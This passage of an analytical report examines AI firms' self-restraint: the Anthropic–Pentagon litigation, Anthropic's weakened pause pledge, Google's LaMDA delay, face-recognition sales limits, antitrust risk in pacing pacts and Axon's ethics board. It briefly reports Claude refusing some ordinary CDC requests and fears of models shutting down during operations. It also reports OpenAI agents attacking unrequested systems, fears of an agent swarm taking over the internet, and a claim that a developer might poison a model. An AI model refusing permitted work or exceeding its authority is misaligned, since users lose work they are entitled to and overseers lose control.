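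The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might poison a later version. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

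The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law during the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, also favored the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

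Katsas read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny the military its use. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The lack of a remote kill switch did not reassure him, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. He thought Hegseth could skip milder measures and make "a clean break", avoiding a slow inquiry into how each major contractor used Claude. He excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later put its case to the Pentagon and lost.

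The majority also noted that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had looked at one such incident and thought it unimportant. In that incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

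The weak point in the majority's argument is the link between the contract and the danger. Katsas worried that "overly constrained" models would shut down and cause operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Training could make a model shut down, but a contract term can't, and Anthropic would have trained Claude whether or not it signed an "any lawful use" clause. The argument works only if a company that insists on restrictions in its contracts is also more likely to build them into its models without the military's consent. That is possible, and the Pentagon's tests of each new version could miss it. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

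Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* on the legal site Lawfare, likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The text gives Katsas some support, since Congress attached "maliciously" to "introduce unwanted function" but not to "manipulate". Henderson's reading still seems better, because Katsas's would let the secretary treat almost any supplier's conditions as a security threat.

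The different definitions explain most of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. But the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, which the statutes can't explain. Katsas found that he excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Lin found that he was punishing its public criticism. On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the term or face the designation, which supports Katsas's finding. Lin's evidence is that nobody at the Pentagon had called the restrictions a security risk in the two years they had existed, and that Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press.

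Katsas's explanation is the more worrying of the two for other companies. A founder might be able to keep a restriction by not speaking publicly if Hegseth was punishing criticism, but not if he was punishing the restriction itself.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

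### A supplier's right to refuse and the military's right to decide

Anthropic's defenders start with an appeal to ordinary commercial freedom. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argued that companies and governments should be free to sell and buy what they want, and that ending the relationship was probably best for both sides. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit, saying that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

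The government's defenders base their case on democratic control of the military. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over Amodei. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), wrote the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued in an AFPI statement that it can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

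This worry has some basis in the negotiations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible, but an officer who had to phone a software company during an attack would reasonably call that a veto, even if it covered only two kinds of use.

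But a fear of depending on one supplier is a reason to use several. The Pentagon did this too. By June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", as Fortune (2026) reported. The best argument for going further is that contractors might build Claude, and its restrictions, into the systems they sell to the military. That risk could justify keeping Claude out of those systems, but it would not justify Hegseth's announcement, which also stopped companies that make truck parts for the army from using Claude in their accounts departments.

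The word "lawful" also settles less than Thayer suggests. The government's own lawyers usually decide first whether a surveillance program is legal, and the people under surveillance may never find out. Amodei objected that some surveillance is legal only because Congress never imagined AI doing it. Congress should decide whether to forbid it, and a contract with one company is a poor substitute for a law. But Congress has not yet acted, and only Anthropic's restriction forbade such surveillance.

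### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI reached an agreement to provide AI for classified government systems. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had settled on a framework before Anthropic's deadline passed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, doubted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meant to serve as the Pentagon's alternative. Still, Hegseth could punish Anthropic without leaving the military short of AI.

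Hegseth's January directive required an "any lawful use" clause in every such contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. It promised a "safety layer" as protection. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called this "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". Amodei, a competitor, wrote the memo on a very bad day, and he later apologized for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. In the same apology, Anthropic said that even OpenAI had come to describe the announcement of its deal as confusing.

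A promise in such a deal can sound like a restriction but add nothing to the law. Suppose a contract allows any lawful use and also says that the customer will not carry out illegal surveillance of Americans. The customer has given up nothing, and if government lawyers later decide that a new program is legal, the contract allows it. To match Anthropic's restriction, a contract would have to forbid some surveillance that is currently legal.

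A technical safeguard could be stronger than either kind of promise if it blocked requests and the supplier controlled it, whereas Anthropic's terms could not block anything. But such a safeguard would come much closer to what Katsas feared, a model that stops working during an operation. It is unclear why the Pentagon would accept one from OpenAI after rejecting a written restriction from Anthropic. Either OpenAI's safety layer was fairly weak, or the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic than to limits on how it could use the technology.

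Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although Google signed its own military AI contract in April.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its sales rate at the time, projected over a full year) was about $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The contract was therefore at most about 0.7% of Anthropic's sales, a smaller share than CVS gave up when it stopped selling tobacco.

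The penalties put far more at risk. Anthropic told Lin that if all of them took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and CFR reported that several defense contractors had also begun to switch.

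It is less clear how much business Anthropic has lost. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but it has reason to estimate high because it is suing over the damage. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, while the government's lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. Other agencies were soon interested again. News reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, while Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials.

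Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled, to $47 billion, by the time it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few months later. Lin credited her injunction for the company's continued success. The injunction can explain only part of that success, because the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. Anthropic also lacked the computing power to serve all its customers, so it could often give a departing customer's capacity to someone else. Some customers may have come because they admired the refusal, but the revenue figures don't distinguish them from those who just wanted a better model.

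In the investor prospectus it published on October 26, Anthropic warned of longer-term risks from the dispute. It said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also wrote that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures," and listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas among the possible results (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It still expected to continue its political advocacy.

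Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages, so these warnings are not forecasts. They do help the founders, because investors who buy shares after reading them will find it harder to complain later that they did not know what the company's principles might cost.

### What founder control did and did not protect

Amodei kept his job, the company grew, and both restrictions stayed in place. Founder control probably helped, since a board of outside investors facing a loss of billions might well have told him to sign. The seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of the shareholder votes after the listing, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. The contract itself, though, was so small that many ordinary boards could have afforded to lose it. Hegseth's ban on all business with military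 contractors would have put much more pressure on the founders, but Lin blocked it after four weeks.

Founder control also works only against people inside the company. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, he might have obtained Claude without the restrictions, no matter who held the votes. A judge and the revenue from other customers protected Anthropic from the government. A smaller AI company that earned half its income from the Pentagon might have to accept its terms, even if the founders were just as determined.

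Anthropic's refusal probably limited the military's use of Claude more than its use of AI overall. The Pentagon wanted AI for any lawful use, and within hours it had an agreement with another supplier. Anthropic can still refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon is now replacing Claude with models from companies that did not insist on those terms.

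## When a competitor sells what the firm held back

Like Anthropic at the Pentagon, any firm that holds back something its competitors will sell may lose the business without preventing the harm. This risk gives even sincere founders a reason to drop a limit on what they sell.

### What it costs to hold back alone

Suppose a cautious firm and its rival can each release the same risky product. The table gives the cautious firm's profit over two years and the total harm from both firms' products, in invented units. The rival's profits mirror the cautious firm's.

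| | Rival holds back | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious firm holds back | Profit 30, harm 0 | Profit 10, harm 36 |
| Cautious firm ships | Profit 90, harm 36 | Profit 50, harm 40 |

If the rival sells the technology, holding back costs the cautious firm 40 units of profit and prevents only 4 units of harm, because most of its customers go to the rival. That is 10 units of profit for each unit of harm prevented. If the rival holds back too, the cautious firm gives up 60 units of profit but prevents 36 units of harm, or about 1.7 units of profit for each unit of harm.

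A founder willing to give up 3 units of profit to prevent one unit of harm will therefore hold back if her rival does and ship if it doesn't, even though her values stay the same. Two founders like her could both hold back or both ship, depending on what each expects the other to do. A founder willing to give up only 1 unit will ship whatever her rival does, although she too would prefer that both held back. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes researchers who called the race among AI labs a collective action problem of this kind.

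The result changes if the rival needs a year to catch up. Suppose each year accounts for half of the amounts in the table. Holding back for both years then costs 50 and prevents 20 units of harm, or 2.5 per unit, so the founder who would pay 3 per unit holds back. If the rival can never copy the product, the cost falls to 1.7 per unit. A rule that binds both firms can also change the result, even when the rival cares only about money. A fine of more than 60 for shipping makes holding back more profitable whatever the other firm does.

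The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. One firm's release can push a hesitating rival to release too, so holding back may prevent more harm than the table suggests. One firm's version may also be safer than the other's, which is the usual argument for shipping first.

### Google's chatbot and the engineers who left

Google had a lead in chatbots and didn't use it. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot called Meena. Google described it in a research paper in January 2020 and developed it into LaMDA. The two engineers wanted to let the public try the chatbot, but executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to the Wall Street Journal. Google demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it inside the company.

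Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that made things up could embarrass a company people trusted for facts, and one that answered questions directly might reduce clicks on the search ads that brought in most of its money. Either concern could have caused delay, so it is hard to say how much of it was restraint in the sense used here.

Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. It opened to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and Google's managers soon declared a "code red". In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to speed up its safety reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6.

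Google's caution probably delayed good public chatbots by a year or two, but the company had no way to keep its lead. It had published much of the underlying research, including a 2017 paper, co-written by Shazeer, that introduced the design behind ChatGPT. California also doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor, so an engineer who disagrees with a limit can leave and build the product elsewhere.

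Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in March 2023. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire back Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their team. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main AI model. He gained more influence by leaving than he had when he was arguing inside Google for a release.

Two months after the deal, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Other families brought similar suits. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, and that November Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with several of the families.

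Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, Futurism reported. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, pending court approval. The company said the service would keep running but that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer.

The lawsuits partly support Google's early caution. A start-up with no established reputation to protect gave teenagers a product that a large company had considered not ready for any users. But Google's executives seem to have worried mostly about offensive or false answers, and a version of LaMDA that passed their tests might still have been bad for a lonely 14-year-old. Google also later paid for the technology and had to defend itself in court over it.

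### Three companies stop selling face recognition to police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies limited their sales of face recognition over four days. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition software for a year but exempted groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft, which had already turned down a California police force, said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law to govern it.

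Microsoft has kept its restriction and extended it in 2024, barring police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Amazon made its one-year ban indefinite in 2021. When the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI had a project involving Rekognition, Amazon denied relaxing the ban and pointed out that the software has many uses besides comparing faces.

IBM's promise proved the narrowest of the three. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract, worth up to £54.7 million, for a system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose.

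Specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia already had most of the police market, so these companies had little to give up. Amazon's best-known police customer was a county sheriff's office in Oregon. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match by software that used algorithms from NEC and another specialist, Rank One. His was the first such case to become public. Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from the web, kept selling to police after the three companies stopped. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used Clearview for nearly a million searches.

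In the model's terms, the three companies held back while their rivals shipped. They lost few sales and probably prevented little harm directly. They may have prevented somewhat more than their sales suggest, since police departments already rented computing from Amazon and Microsoft and could have added face recognition cheaply. (Axon, the main American maker of police body cameras, had refused in 2019 to add face matching to them.)

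Amazon and Microsoft asked for a rule that would bind everyone. Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress enough time to write one. Congress passed no such law, and two restrictions that the companies had called temporary became permanent by default. The restrictions lasted because they cost the companies little money.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The cautious founder in the model likewise holds back while she has a lead and releases her product once a rival has caught up. Anthropic's delay let ChatGPT become the best-known chatbot.

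In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out the safeguards its models would need as they grew more capable. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If those safeguards weren't ready, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

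The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic (2026) says the promise pushed its engineers to build filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and that the company put these filters into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

Anthropic also loosened the policy several times. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was about to apply. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was large numbers of outsiders getting past the filters. That may well be right, but the company made the change about a week before announcing that it had met the standard.

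On February 24, 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, removing the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. The table compares the old version with the new one (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| | Earlier versions | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause | Delay in two situations only |
| Role of competitors | An exception if others were reckless | Decides whether Anthropic must delay |
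| Standard for future models | Required safeguards | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Safety plans | Mostly commitments | Public goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, some with outside review |

The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then wait until it contains the risk at least as well as they do.

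That leaves out the case in the upper right corner of the payoff table, where a careless rival is close behind or already ahead. Anthropic need not delay in that case, which it considered likely enough to rewrite the policy for. Both exceptions also depend on evidence about competitors' unreleased models that Anthropic will rarely have.

### Anthropic's reasons, and what they leave out

Anthropic mainly argued, as in the model, that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark Semafor also quotes in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

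Anthropic gave three other reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results came in. Second, governments had not acted, though Anthropic had hoped they would once the dangers became visible. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security strong enough to stop the most capable spy agencies is "currently not possible".

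Each of these fairly describes the problem, but the last is a strange reason to drop a promise to pause, because the promise was for the case in which safeguards proved too hard to build in time. Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It said it had considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which was at least honest.

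Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, in which a careless rival forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment before keeping it had required much sacrifice, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused.

Critics thought this mattered for every AI company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any lab's safety commitments worthless. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to weaken them further. By July 2026, Axios was reporting in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that companies across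 the industry were retreating. The order of events fits the cycle CAIS described, but other companies had their own commercial reasons to retreat and may have done so without Anthropic's example.

The defenders' best answer is that a promise everyone expects a company to break does no good, so a modest one it keeps is better. That argument depends on how firm the new promises are, and Anthropic published three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

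The rewritten policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over the Pentagon contract. That week, the same leaders kept one limit despite the government's threat and dropped another without any outside threat. The financial stakes seem to explain the difference. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, but if it had paused for long, it could have lost its place among the leading labs and, with it, most of its revenue. Loss of founder control can't explain the result, because under the policy's own terms the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees who elect most of its members.

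### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

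More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the economist Oliver Hart, who helped develop the idea of "amoral drift" in public companies. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Max Tegmark, who campaigns to slow AI down, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up, both signed. Signers who disagree that much can't all have the same complaint, so their number shows how widely people distrust Anthropic but is weak evidence for any particular accusation.

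Anthropic's own documents contain good evidence for the charge that it is racing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that using AI to build better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is also true, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly" in February, because it announced and explained that rewrite the same day. The word better fits the narrower changes of 2025.

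Amodei gave his account of the conflict that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic had made many mistakes, but he argued that a leading company can pull its competitors toward safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as a reporting rule, but few competitors would stop training models to win over an engineer.

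He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, unlike the 2023 policy, which tied a pause to published thresholds. Despite the criticism, investors put more than $81 billion into the share sale, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

### The calls to slow down together

If a firm that holds back alone loses too much to its competitors, the obvious remedy is for all of them to hold back at once. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On September 9, OpenAI made its own appeal to slow the race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

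Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

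He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He accepted that putting safety first would require sacrifices, and OpenAI also ruled out a share sale in 2026. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, also responded favorably.

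These endorsements committed the chief executives to little, because each could support a slower pace without slowing first. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus, the company would host evaluators whatever others did, but any other slowing had to cover the whole industry. A draft safety bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress didn't include pacing. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said in a post that the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

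In November Amodei asked for legislation setting speed limits on self-improving AI, and said Anthropic had taken first voluntary steps toward such rules. He also called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's offer in June. The offer was conditional on others pausing, so he may have concluded that they never would.

### Why a pact might be illegal

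The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead, a specialist in antitrust and AI, thinks a joint pause looks a lot like one.

Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat a catastrophe that could kill outsiders differently, but no lawyer can promise that, and a company that loses pays triple damages.

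The stronger a pact to pause, the greater the legal risk. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but nothing stops a rival from continuing. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend in court than a formal pact. A formal pact is the most likely to hold but carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would let rivals trust one another are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

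Within a week, on September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of products people pay for. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew the antitrust risk, but they don't allege that the safety fears are fake.

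Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

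The suspicion has some basis. The payoff table assumes that joint restraint costs both firms money. But if slower releases let the leading labs spend less on computing while charging the same prices, a pact would raise their profits, and they would want one even if their products were harmless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf concluded that the industry should not set its own pace.

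Congress could solve the antitrust problem by requiring every lab to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. His argument probably applies better to sharing test results than to agreeing on when to release a model.

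### Checking that everyone has slowed

A legal pact would still need a way to detect cheating, because a firm that secretly continued while the others waited would collect the 90 units in the table. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training its most powerful models for six months. None of these details had been worked out, and no lab paused.

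Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap by working inside AI companies, as bank supervisors do inside large banks. They could notice an undeclared training run or a skipped safety test. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for other companies.

Evaluators would find pace harder to measure. An inspector can count chips, but a lab can also improve its models by finding better methods on the same chips, and experts could honestly disagree about how much those methods sped up its progress. Evaluators also see only the labs that let them in. Amodei's third step, agreement with China, would need inspections that neither government has accepted, and he says that verifying compliance there would be difficult.

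## Ethics boards that can only advise

Before AI labs offered to let in outside evaluators, several technology companies had appointed boards of outsiders to advise them on ethics. Such a board can give a founder better reasons to hold a product back, and it may warn the public if the company goes ahead anyway. Axon, the body-camera maker, had one for four years. The board's members published their opinions of the company, and most eventually resigned publicly.

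### What the members could see and say

An ethics board's influence depends on who appoints it, how early it sees new products, what it can publish, and whether managers must follow its advice. Rick Smith founded Axon as Taser, named after its electric stun weapon, and still runs it. The company set up its AI ethics board in 2018 and picked the first members. They suggested later members, whom the board approved. By 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) gives their pay as $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

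Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it. The members wanted to see products before design work began, because changes become expensive later. At first, Axon spent much of the meetings on presentations, and once told the members about a product only shortly before they had to discuss it. It later started sending briefings in advance and planning meetings around its development schedule.

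The members of Axon's ethics board signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could talk freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but not while it was in development or after Axon had dropped it. The agreements let engineers speak openly to the board, but also meant that the public might never hear of a product the board had talked Axon out of.

Axon did not have to follow the board's advice. The board's job was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products." Some civil-rights advocates declined to join, partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. In April 2018, about 40 groups wrote to the new board that live face recognition on body cameras was unethical under any safeguards.

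### Advice the founder already agreed with

In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to develop face matching, which identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. The members concluded that it worked poorly on moving cameras in bad light and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of color. Smith accepted the advice. He said Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*.

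The board may not have changed Smith's mind much. He had said in August 2018 that facial recognition was too inaccurate for police to act on, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were putting face matching into a product. But the published advice turned his opinion into a public position, which is harder to drop quietly.

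Less famous decisions offer better evidence of the board's influence. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting material from social media and adopted nearly all the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, a police-car camera that reads license plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, ran the board's daily work, and its director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

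The board's 2019 advice on face matching was also provisional. Civil-rights groups had said the technology should never be used, whereas the board said it was not yet reliable enough. The board planned to discuss whether face matching on body cameras could ever be justified if accuracy improved.

### The Taser drone

Smith wanted police to have alternatives to guns. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, he imagined a Taser-armed drone stopping a gunman at a daycare center within two seconds. Axon later estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share its analysis with reporters.

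The board studied the armed drone for more than a year. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The majority accepted that the drone could save lives and that Axon was willing to add safeguards. But they noted that officers had already misused Tasers on children and people in restraints, and that some departments did not enforce their own rules, according to the Policing Project's summary of a later report by the members who resigned.

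On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. The board had never considered this use. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman told reporters he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board.

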